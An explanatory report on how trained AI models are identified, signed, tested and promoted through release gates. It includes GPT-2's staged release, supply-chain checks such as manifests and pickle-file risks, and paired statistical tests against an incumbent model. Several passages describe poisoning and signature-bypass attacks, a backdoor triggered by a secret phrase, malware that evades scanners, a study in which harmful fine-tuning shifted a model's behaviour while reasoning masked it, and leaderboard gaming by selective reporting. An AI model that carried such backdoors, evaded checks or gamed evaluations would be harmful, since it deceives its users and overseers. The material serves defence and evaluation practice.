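# Release states for trained AI models: what must be checked before a model moves from local candidate to deployment

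## What a release state is, and what a gate decides

A release state is a recorded status for a trained AI model that specifies who may use it, for what purpose, and on what evidence. AI laboratories and publishers of open models keep many versions of their models at once. For example, one version may be on a researcher's machine, while others are used by employees, by paying customers, or by strangers on their own computers. Moving a version from one state to another requires a decision at a gate, where someone reviews stated evidence and then moves the model, holds it where it is, or sends it back.

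### From a set of files to a candidate

A trained model is a set of files, together called the model artifact. The largest holds the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A configuration file describes the network's size and layout so that software can load the weights. A language model also needs a tokenizer, which splits text into the short pieces that the network processes, and usually a chat template, which lays out a conversation in the format used during training. Some models also have an adapter, a small extra set of weights that alters the behaviour of the main set. Changing any of these files can change the model's answers, even when the main weights stay the same.

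During training, software saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Most are never put forward for use. A candidate is a checkpoint that a developer has proposed for some further use but nobody has yet approved. If an earlier version already does that job, it is the incumbent. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts pharmaceutical sales, applies the same distinction to retraining. New training produces a candidate, and the current model stays in place until a review has compared the two and the record shows who approved the change.

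Before ordinary software is released, a reviewer can work out what it does by reading the source code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates "symbolic" artifacts, such as scripts and prompt templates, from "trained" artifacts, such as checkpoints. Scripts can be reviewed by reading them, but nobody can infer a checkpoint's behaviour from inspection alone. A digital fingerprint can confirm that two copies of a checkpoint match, but it can't show how either copy will treat an angry customer. A gate for a trained model therefore has to rest on running the model, and the results describe the version that ran.

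### Access, verification and authorised use

A model's release state specifies who has access to the model, what anyone has verified about it, and which use somebody has authorised. Knowing one of these does not establish the other two, and calling a model "released" is not a judgement of its quality.

A publicly available model can be less tested than a similar private one, as happened in August 2019. OpenAI had not published the largest version of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, but four outside research organisations were already studying that version for misuse, bias and detectability. The same month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published the weights of a replica that two master's students had trained. Their evidence was some sample text and a finding that the replica predicted text about as well as the original on most test sets.

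Authorised use is the easiest of the three to overlook. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines testing and validation as establishing that a model performs well enough for deployment, and deployment as putting the model into a larger decision system. What counts as "well enough" depends on that system. An error rate that may be acceptable when a model drafts replies for a human agent to check would be unacceptable if it issued refunds by itself. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) make the same point about safety in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*. A finished product adds prompts, an interface and perhaps a content filter, which can introduce safeguards or risks that the model alone does not have.

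The table places seven common activities on the three axes.

| Activity | Who has access | What anyone has verified | Which use has authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating a candidate | The training team | Little beyond measurements from the training run | Consideration for a further state |
| Private experimentation | Chosen people inside the developer | Whatever they happen to try | Exploration |
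| Training | The training team | Results for earlier checkpoints only | Changing the weights |
| Independent evaluation | The developer and an outside tester | A growing body of results on one version | Testing |
| Public preview | Outside users who accept a warning label | Enough to satisfy the developer, which may be little | Trial use, subject to change or withdrawal |
| Public release | All eligible customers, or anyone who downloads the files | No fixed amount | Whatever the terms or licence allow |
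| Deployment | The users of one service | Ideally, the model together with its prompts and tools | One stated use |

Models can go through the activities in these rows in different orders and skip some of them. A company can deploy a model to its own staff and never release it. A publisher can put weights online with no preview and no outside test. Laws also have their own definitions of when a release has happened. Training is the hardest activity to place in the order because it can follow any of the others. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a cycle in which observations from deployed systems feed back into the training data, and newly observed failures lead to more training. Each further round produces a new artifact, but the developer's existing results are about the old one. If the change was small, the old results may still be a decent guide, but someone has to argue for that and preferably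 test it.

A model's name is not enough to identify the version that was tested. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026, changing its response style and removing a writing feature, but kept the name. Test results from before that date therefore describe a slightly different model from the one customers used after the update.

### The parts of a gate

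Suppose a retailer runs a customer-support model that answers questions about orders, returns and refunds. Engineers train the incumbent, version 11, further on recent conversations and propose the result, version 12, as its replacement. A gate for that move needs six things.

- The exact artifact, meaning the particular weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template and adapter that make up version 12. The engineers must identify them closely enough that nobody can confuse them with a copy retrained a week later, which is one job of a model registry, a catalogue of versions and their records.
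- The proposed use. Here it might be answering customers directly, with no power to issue refunds.
- The evidence, chiefly a comparison of versions 11 and 12 on the same support questions.
- A pass rule, preferably in writing before the results come in. For instance, version 12 must resolve at least as many questions as version 11 and must not give wrong refund advice more often.
- A person who decides, and who has authority over this use.
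- A route back to version 11 if version 12 turns out badly.

If the engineers train version 12 for another day after the comparison, the first item changes and the third becomes outdated. The gate review must then be repeated, at least for anything the extra training might have affected.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, turns much of this list into conditions an outsider could check. The deployed artifact must be the evaluated artifact. The instructions, tools and settings around it must also match, except those that should differ between test and live environments. The evidence must come from that configuration, not from a predecessor. The approval must cover what the organisation deploys, come from someone entitled to give it, and be given in the right order relative to the evidence, which rules out signing on Monday for a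 test that finishes on Wednesday.

Azarang also grades gates by depth. Level 0 has no gate. Level 1 requires a person's approval but no evidence. Level 2 requires an automated test to pass but does not tie the result to a particular artifact. Level 3 adds that tie, and level 4 adds an approval that refers to the same artifact. Levels 1 and 2 give different kinds of assurance, and Azarang does not claim that level 2 is safer. The preprint opens with a real case in which the tie was missing. A software pipeline had an evaluation suite and a gate that could block promotions, but the gate allowed one even though the identity field was empty in all fourteen evidence records. The tests had run and the gate had worked as configured, but nobody could tell from the records which system the evidence described.

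None of this determines how well a model must perform to pass. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) regard judging acceptable risk as arguably the hardest step in deciding whether to release a general-purpose model, because it is both a technical and a moral judgement. They argue that, under the EU's AI Act, neither the safety engineers nor their managers should make the moral judgement alone. The retailer can probably agree on a pass rule with its own support staff and lawyers, but it is much less clear who is entitled to set one for a general-purpose model whose failures affect strangers.

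A gate before an irreversible move needs stronger evidence than a gate before a reversible one, because the decision-maker cannot plan on noticing a mistake and undoing it. The retailer can restore version 11 if it kept the matching data definitions and settings as well as the weights. *Phorecaster365* points out that a model file alone does not reproduce the earlier service. A rollback cannot undo wrong advice that customers have already received, but it stops the harm from growing. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can likewise withdraw access, but a developer that publishes the weights cannot recall other people's copies.

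### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early and much-disputed attempt to spread one release over several gates. On February 14, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not publish the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights), because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It published a version with 124 million parameters instead, and called the decision an experiment. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. OpenAI's May post gives the sizes of the same three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million, which shows that a label may not reliably identify an artifact.

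OpenAI used the months between stages to study the models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes partnerships with four research organisations, which worked on the larger models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies, and the resulting models produced usable propaganda. OpenAI staff monitored public forums and found talk of misuse but no sign that anyone was building the tools for it. They acknowledged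 that this monitoring would not detect governments or sophisticated criminals.

OpenAI also tried to build software that could recognise GPT-2's output. In one setting, a simple detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger detector reached about 95% on text from the largest model.

This was good evidence for its time, and the partners could study the very model that was up for release. But the process had no pass rule. OpenAI listed the factors it weighed, including ease of use, demand for beneficial uses and the likelihood that others would replicate the model, but it set no thresholds. In August OpenAI wrote that a working detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. In November its detector was about 95% accurate, which OpenAI said was not enough for a detector to be used alone,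 and it published the full model anyway. Publishing may well have been the right decision. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and Gokaslan and colleagues put the cost of their replica at about $50,000 of cloud computing, so withholding the original was becoming less useful. OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or malicious use might change its plan, but outsiders could not have known which result would stop the release. Solaiman and colleagues themselves saw an urgent need for principled frameworks for such decisions.

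Criticism had begun long before. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported a largely negative reaction from academic language researchers within a day of the announcement. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not to academics, had listed risks instead of rigorously assessing them, and had given no date or plan for release. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the model hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious replication. In The Gradient, Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) argued that people learn to discount deceptive technology by knowing about it, as they did with Photoshop, and asked OpenAI at least to commit to a release date. A reply in the same magazine,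 *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed the assumption that wider access is good in itself.

The partnerships partly addressed EFF's complaint about access. Zhang's request is harder to reconcile with a gate, because a release that happens on a fixed date whatever the tests find is only a delay. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford, later proposed a way to choose the testers. It recommended audits during a staged release, with a neutral board deciding who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing access for reporting unflattering results.

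### Solaiman's gradient

Irene Solaiman, first author of the GPT-2 report, later ordered the options for access into six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system, and outsiders may not know it exists. The next level is gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2. With hosted access, people use the model through an interface on the developer's servers. With cloud or API access, they can send it requests from their own programs and sometimes train it further. A downloadable model includes its weights but lacks some other component, such as the training data. A fully open model includes every component. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks are harder for the developer to control.

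Solaiman uses "gating" more narrowly to mean choosing who gets access, which is a separate choice from the form of access. Such gating works tolerably for hosted models, where the developer can revoke an account, but is unreliable for downloads, because approved users can share the files. Weights can also get out by accident. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked twelve days after the hosted release.

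The gradient has been useful because it replaced an argument about "open" versus "closed" with a set of distinct options. But it only orders access, so a model's place on it doesn't show what has been tested or which use has been approved. It is also an incomplete measure of access. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes whether a component is available from whether people can use it in practice, which depends on resources and usability. Most people can't run weights that need a room full of specialised chips, even if they can download them.

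Staged release also fits awkwardly among the six levels because it describes a schedule, while the other five describe a position. The term has since acquired a second meaning. The forum post *Staged release*, whose author admits to having just made the proposal up, suggests that laboratories first offer a frontier model to trusted or closely watched users, or without the option of further training, and widen access as they fix problems. The two kinds of staged release provide different evidence. Each stage of GPT-2 put out a different model, so public use of the 774-million-parameter model gave only indirect evidence about the 1.5-billion-parameter one. When a developer widens access to a single hosted model, what it learns from early users applies directly to the version later users get, unless the developer retrains it in between.

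## Recording exactly which model is under review

Developers can tie the evidence to one set of files by calculating a fingerprint from the files' contents and putting it in the test results, the approval and the deployment record. Writing a name such as "version 12" in the empty identity fields of Azarang's example would not have been enough to do this.

### From a training output to a local candidate

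A checkpoint becomes a local candidate once someone other than its author could review it. The reviewer needs every file the model uses, evidence that the files load on another machine, and a record of where they came from.

Missing files are easy to overlook on the training machine, where the software may pick up a tokenizer left over from an earlier project. Reviewers can catch them by copying the candidate's files to a clean machine, loading the model there, and comparing its outputs on a few fixed prompts with its earlier outputs. TensorFlow Extended (TFX), a toolkit for building machine-learning pipelines, automates part of this check with a component called InfraValidator. TensorFlow says the component checks that a model is "mechanically servable" in production. A model that passes can load and respond, but its responses may still be poor.

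The origin record should name the base model and its exact version, the training data, the revision of the training code, the settings, and the licences on the base model and data. The retailer will need these details if a flaw turns up in the base model, or if a customer asks it to stop using a conversation and it has to find which versions were trained on that conversation. MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking experiments, can fill in part of the record because it links each registered model to the run that produced it.

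Public records are much less complete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Models trained from scratch have no base model to name, so the 29.6% figure overstates the problem, but every trained model has training data. In a closer audit of 6,664 models, 93.4% had no licence file, although some may state a licence elsewhere on their pages.

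### Hashing the files

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same hash, while changing one character gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so reviewers can compare two hashes instead of two very large files.

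When a model has several files, developers must also decide which ones to hash. Industry participants at a September 2024 meeting still listed this as an open question, according to *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025). A year later, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommended covering the whole collection with one signed list, called a manifest. If developers sign the files separately, the files can become mismatched, and users have several signatures to check. The procedure for version 12 of the retailer's support model is as follows.

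1. Calculate the SHA-256 hash of each file.
2. Write a manifest that lists every path beside its hash, in a fixed order and format, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. Hash the manifest. The result, called the root hash, identifies the whole set with one value.
4. Sign the manifest.
5. At every later gate, check the signature, recalculate the hashes from the files on disk, and compare each one with the manifest. Stop if any hash differs, or if a file is missing or unlisted.

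Suppose version 12 has two weight files (large models are often split into several, called shards), a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template. After testing, an engineer adds one line to the template, a default instruction to keep answers about refunds short. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash when tested | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, shard 1 | 8c41… | 8c41… |
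| Weights, shard 2 | e07b… | e07b… |
| Configuration | 35da… | 35da… |
| Tokenizer | b692… | b692… |
| Chat template | 4f18… | **d3a5…** |
| Manifest (root hash) | 71ce… | **0b9f…** |

Both weight files are unchanged, and the record of how the team trained them still applies. But the root hash is new and the old manifest no longer matches the files, so the team needs a new manifest. The comparison with version 11 describes the set whose root hash begins 71ce. The new instruction might cause the model to leave out an exception in the returns policy, so the team also needs to repeat at least the refund tests.

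A team that had hashed only the weights would have missed this. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that this kind of partial signing is common, and that people often edit templates and other small files after signing. The attack it studies relies on changes the signature doesn't cover, so it fails if a defender signs the entire bundle and verifies it when the model runs.

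CoSAI advises signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. Users should verify the files right after downloading them and, ideally, again just before loading them into memory.

### Signing the manifest

A hash helps only someone who has the correct value to compare it with. An attacker who replaces the model on a server can also replace an unsigned manifest. To create a digital signature, the developer uses a private key to calculate a value from the manifest. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key's holder signed that exact manifest.

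*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models, developed at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). An OMS signature covers a list of files and their hashes, which can include weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file beside the model, so it works with any model format and publishers don't have to repackage the model. Signers can use an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore.

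Sigstore is an open-source signing service that spares developers from guarding a long-lived private key, which a thief could use to sign anything. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training job itself sign the model. The job proves its identity with a login token, and a certificate authority issues it a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, so anyone can verify them after the certificate has expired. The log also lets anyone monitoring it see when a rogue insider signs a model under the company's name, though Sigstore presents it as a way to stop such releases.

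Whoever verifies the model must also specify whose signature to expect. The OMS command for checking a Sigstore signature takes the signer's identity and identity provider as inputs. If the retailer accepted any valid signature, a stranger could sign a doctored copy of version 12 and the copy would pass the check.

Several publishers have adopted OMS. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype with Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, that signs models automatically during upload. These signatures cannot reveal a change made before the upload. IBM offers signature checks for its Granite models but labels the feature experimental. One line of its instructions lists the checking library as version 1.0.1, but the next line installs version 1.1.1.

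*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers sign their models, but signature checks must still be enforced manually when a service downloads one. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that automates the check for Kubernetes, a system for running services across many machines. The tool adds a verification step before a service starts, but only if someone has labelled that service for checking.

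### What a signature proves about the model's history

A valid signature on version 12's manifest proves that the files have not changed since signing and that a particular key or identity signed them. It does not prove that version 12 gives correct refund advice. It also does not prove that these are the files a reviewer approved, because version 11 has a valid signature too.

CoSAI describes further claims that signers can attach, covering how a developer made a model and from what inputs, as well as its properties, such as a benchmark score. A signature ties each claim to the signer's identity, but the claim may still be false. CoSAI responds that users who catch a signer in a false claim can trust that signer less in future. That approach is reasonable for a market over several years, but it doesn't help the retailer decide about version 12 this week.

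Provenance, the record of where software came from and how it was made, is harder to fake if the platform that does the work writes it instead of the developer. The *Build* track of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out levels of assurance for provenance in ordinary software. Level 0 has no requirements. Level 1 requires an automatic record of who built the software, by what process and from what main inputs, though anyone could forge it. At level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, so later tampering breaks the signature. Level 3 requires a hardened platform that keeps its signing keys out of reach of user-defined steps and prevents one run from influencing another. If the retailer's training platform met level 3, the engineer who wrote the training script could not forge the record of what it did without a difficult attack on the platform.

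However, SLSA does not assess the quality of source code or protect against a malicious producer. An artifact's SLSA level also does not depend on the levels of its dependencies, which for a model include its base model and training data. Version 12 could therefore have an accurate level 3 record showing that a secure platform trained it, even though an attacker had planted the conversations it was trained on.

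Much of the work on verifying a model's provenance is still only planned. Sigstore calls trusted provenance a future step. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif points out that signing model files does not cover the origin of training data. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, can describe a model's lineage but provide no way to verify it cryptographically.

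### When users run a compressed copy

Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the files that the original developer signed. A quantized copy stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. It has different bytes, a different hash and often a different publisher. That publisher can sign the copy, but the signature proves only who published it. A dishonest publisher could add a backdoor and the signature would still be valid.

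One way to check a quantized copy is to repeat the conversion and see whether the hashes match. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined how often published information makes this possible. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories offering models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, 198 contained model weights. None of the 198 recorded the full software environment used for the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for it, so under a test that required a complete record, outsiders could re-create none of them. The original weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148.

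Liu and Tsai showed that a file can sometimes be reproduced even when part of its record is missing. They chose eight files from four repositories by one publisher that disclosed an unusual amount of information. Using only the published information, they reproduced one file. They then supplied two missing details: a compiler setting that affects how the processor rounds certain sums, and the precision chosen for each part of the model. With these, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor, and five matched on another. They could not reproduce the eighth, which came from an older software release, in any environment they tried.

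The rounding differences had almost no effect on quality. In one test, the compiler setting changed a standard measure of prediction error by 0.06%, which was indistinguishable from zero. A hash cannot distinguish a harmless difference like that from sabotage. Liu and Tsai tried statistical tests instead, but a targeted edit to the weights evaded them. If the retailer compresses version 12, it should record the conversion settings, keep the calibration file, and treat the output as a new candidate with its own manifest and tests.

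### Model files that can run code

Loading a model can itself be dangerous. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has traditionally saved models in pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the stored objects when it loads the file. Some instructions call functions, so an attacker can add one that runs a system command.

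A malicious pickle copy of version 12 could send the retailer's passwords to an outside server while loading, then answer customers normally. The earlier reload test would run the same malicious code, which is a good reason to run it on a machine with no secrets and no network connection. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's documentation warns against loading untrusted pickle files for this reason.

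Hugging Face introduced the safetensors format in 2022 as an alternative. A safetensors file has a header that describes the stored arrays, followed by the numbers in them. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to execute. The format protects only the weights file. Some repositories also include their own Python code for loading an unusual model, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) treats that code as a separate risk.

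Old formats persist partly because safer loaders can fail on existing models. PyTorch has a restricted loader that accepts only weights, but *PickleBall* (2025) found that 15% of Hugging Face repositories offering only pickle models had at least one model this loader could not load. In October 2026, *DITTO* (2026) found pickle still in use on public sites.

Hugging Face scans uploads with several tools, but scanners miss some attacks. *ShadowPickle* (2026) presents three attacks that evade current scanners, based on tests of ten scanners and four model-sharing sites. Other known evasion methods include code that waits before acting and code that first checks what kind of machine it is on. *DITTO* describes a trade-off in existing scanners between covering every file and flagging the right ones. Its own scanner missed no malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones, but it was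 tested on the paper's own benchmark, which cannot include attacks that haven't been invented yet.

Even a perfect malware scanner would miss harmful behaviour stored in the weights. If someone trained version 12 to promise a refund whenever a customer typed a secret phrase, the file would contain only numbers and no malicious code. A gate can sensibly refuse all pickle files, as in a sample policy from CoSAI, but it still has to test the model's behaviour.

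### Stages, aliases and blessings

Once the team has identified version 12, it needs to record how far that version has got. MLflow traditionally offered four fixed stages, called None, Staging, Production and Archived. According to ZenML, a pipeline tool that works with MLflow, aliases are now the more flexible replacement. An alias is a label that a team chooses, such as "champion" for the model in use, and MLflow stores it as a pointer to a version number. One version can have several aliases, which suits a team that uses the same model in two services but wants to replace it at different times. Moving an alias doesn't show that a version passed its tests or was approved, so the team also has to keep the test results and the approval somewhere.

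Amazon Web Services (AWS) puts more emphasis on who may make the change. In its SageMaker service, teams define their own stages, such as Development and Production, and give a model a status within each. AWS's *Staging Construct for your Model Lifecycle* explains how administrators can let only certain roles change a model's stage or status, so that a data scientist, for example, cannot promote a model to Production. According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, marking a version as Approved can start its deployment automatically. A permission rule does not ensure that the approver reads the test results first, so a team relying on it alone would be at level 1 on Azarang's scale.

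TFX can make the decision without a person. As TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* explains, the Evaluator runs a new model and a baseline, such as the model now in service, on the same data. If the new model meets the developer's criteria, the Evaluator marks it as "blessed". TensorFlow specifies that another component, the Pusher, copies a model to the serving system only if the Evaluator has blessed it.

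| Mechanism | What changes the state | What the state refers to | What the team must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow alias | Someone moves the label | A version number, until the label moves again | Test results and an approval |
| SageMaker stage and status | Someone with the right role updates the record | A registered version | Evidence for the decision |
| TFX blessing | The new model meets set criteria against a baseline | The model that the Evaluator compared | A person who authorises the use |

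A team can combine these, for instance by requiring a blessing before a manager may approve a version.

### Approving a hash instead of an alias

Aliases are convenient because people can move them, but this also lets a team test one model and ship another. Suppose the retailer's test job loads whichever version has the alias "candidate". On Monday that is version 12, and it passes. On Tuesday a colleague finishes version 13 and moves the alias to it, following the team's usual practice. On Wednesday a manager reads Monday's report and approves "candidate" for release. The deployment job loads "candidate", and customers start talking to version 13, which nobody has tested, even though the logs show a test, an approval and a deployment in the correct order.

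To prevent this, the test job should look up the alias once, at the start, and write the version number and root hash into its report. The manager then approves that root hash. Before release, the deployment job recalculates the hash from the files it is about to load and stops if it doesn't match the approved one, as it would have done on Wednesday. Approving version number 12 instead of the hash would also have caught this mistake, but it would not catch a template that someone edited on the server after downloading the model. The alias is still useful for finding the current model and for rolling back, since the team can point "champion" at version 11 again and check the files against the root hash approved for that version.

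Only people who have the model's files can do this check. Customers of a hosted model receive only its answers, so they cannot hash the weights. Sharif writes that no production system signs individual answers to tie them to a specific model version, so customers must trust the provider about which version they are using.

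## Testing a candidate against the model it would replace

Once the retailer has recorded version 12's root hash, it can test whether version 12 is good enough to replace version 11. Testers usually give both models the same questions, compare their answers, and apply a rule for how much worse the candidate may be. Developers of powerful models test separately for dangerous capabilities.

### Choosing the questions and writing the rule

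A fixed test set lets a team judge every candidate on the same questions. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing models that sort text into categories, stores its test texts with a manifest of their hashes. It keeps the results of the last accepted version, runs each new candidate on the same texts, and reports a failure if the candidate's results are too much worse. Engineers can run a small sample while they work and the full set before a release.

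The retailer might test both versions on 1,000 past customer questions, 900 about orders and 100 about refunds. Suppose version 12 answers 20 more order questions correctly than version 11, but 15 fewer refund questions. Its overall score is half a point higher, even though its refund score is 15 points lower. The team should therefore split the results by task and by user group, such as customers who write in Spanish.

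Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found the same problem in tests of behaviour. He trained two small open models on subtly harmful medical advice, which made them more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests. A single score across all his questions would have missed the change. When one model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning switched off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If the retailer tests version 12 with reasoning on and then turns reasoning off to save money, it needs to test again.

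The test set should also include past failures. If version 9 wrongly told customers that they couldn't return sale items, every later version should answer several differently worded questions about returning them.

Writing the pass rule in advance stops the team from picking whichever measure makes the candidate look best. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a small research project, has an unusually strict written rule. A candidate must beat the current model on a statistical test, and its accuracy on any earlier release's test set may not drop by more than 5 percentage points. A check that nobody ran counts as a failure. If a fault in the test software spoils an attempt, the attempt counts as unsolved for the model that made it, so nobody can drop questions that hurt a model's score.

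### Comparing answers question by question

Suppose the two versions answer the 1,000 questions as follows.

| | Version 11 right | Version 11 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 12 right** | 740 | 45 |
| **Version 12 wrong** | 60 | 155 |

Version 11 scores 80.0% and version 12 scores 78.5%. On 895 questions they did equally well or equally badly, so the whole difference comes from the other 105. Let n be the number of questions, b the number that only the candidate got right, and c the number that only the incumbent got right. Then:

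difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error estimates how far the measured difference would typically be from the true one because of chance in which questions the team chose and how the models answered. The second formula comes from scoring each question +1 if only the candidate was right, −1 if only the incumbent was right, and 0 otherwise. The difference is the average of these scores, and the formula is the usual standard error of an average.

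Here the difference is (45 − 60)/1,000, or −1.5 points. The standard error is √(105 − 0.225)/1,000, or about 1.0 point.

If the team ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be about 1.8 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing because models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the noise from the choice of questions cancels out. Pairing requires no extra runs if the team has kept the individual results. The team can reduce the noise further by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this can let controlled comparisons detect differences several times smaller.

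The formula assumes the questions are independent. If the retailer takes four questions from each of 250 conversations, a model that misunderstands one customer may fail all four. Miller gives a correction for such groups, which made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test. Kaplan cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. He also recommends comparing a model with itself. Two runs of version 11 should show no real difference, so any gap between them indicates how much of a result could come from random variation in its answers.

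### Why "not significantly worse" is not enough

The retailer's data are reasonably consistent with a difference between versions 12 and 11 of about −3.5 to +0.5 points (the 95% confidence interval). This range includes zero, so version 12 is "not significantly worse" than version 11. But it also includes a loss of 3 points, which the retailer might find unacceptable.

Suppose a non-inferiority rule allows a loss of at most 2 points. The team must show that the loss is within this margin, allowing for uncertainty, so it subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the measured difference to get a one-sided 95% lower bound. The bound is −3.2, which is below the −2 limit, so version 12 fails. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) distinguishes this rule from two weaker ones that teams can confuse with it.

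| Rule | Number the team compares with −2 | Version 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The measured loss is within the margin | −1.5 | Passes |
| The test has not detected a loss beyond the margin | +0.2 (upper bound) | Passes |
| The test has shown that the loss is within the margin | −3.2 (lower bound) | Fails |

The choice of rule can greatly affect how often a bad model is released. *Certifying Model Upgrades* works through a case in which the candidate's true loss is 20 points, the margin is 5 and the standard error is 10. The "no detected loss" rule would release this candidate about 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time. The calculation assumes normally distributed errors, but the reason for the difference applies widely. Under the "no detected loss" rule, a small or noisy test makes a bad model easier to release. The rule becomes even easier to pass when a team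 checks many groups of questions and widens its bounds to avoid false alarms.

Under the stricter rule, with 1,000 questions and this much disagreement between the models, a candidate exactly as good as version 11 would fail more than a third of the time. If version 12 really is 1.5 points worse, the team would need more than 11,000 questions to have a 50% chance of showing that the loss is under 2 points. A 2-point margin would be nearly useless for a small group such as 100 refund questions, where the same rate of disagreement would give a standard error of about 3.2 points. The team could write more refund questions, accept a wider margin, or let version 11 keep answering refund questions until version 12 passes.

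*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends non-inferiority tests when a candidate has some other advantage, such as lower cost. Statistics can't determine the margin, which is the most accuracy the team is willing to lose for that advantage, so the team has to choose it. The team should also keep an older version as a second comparison, because if each replacement may lose 2 points against the last one, five replacements could lose 10.

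### Picking the best of several checkpoints

If the team trains ten checkpoints, tests them all, and proposes the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high, because each score is partly luck and picking the highest favors lucky results. If the ten are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. With 27 checkpoints, the figure is about 2. Testing the checkpoints on the same questions makes their errors partly correlated, which reduces this selection bias but doesn't remove it.

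The engineers should choose the best candidate using one set of questions and compare it with version 11 using another. Only the second result should count in the release decision. If version 12 fails and the engineers use that result to decide what to train next, they need new questions to compare the next candidate with version 11.

Selection bias became the subject of a public dispute in 2025. On the website Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many private versions on the site and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the authors worked for Cohere, a company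 that enters its own models in the ranking.

To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. The researchers also simulated testing more versions, but their estimates are hard to reconcile. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while another gives about 50 points from testing twenty.

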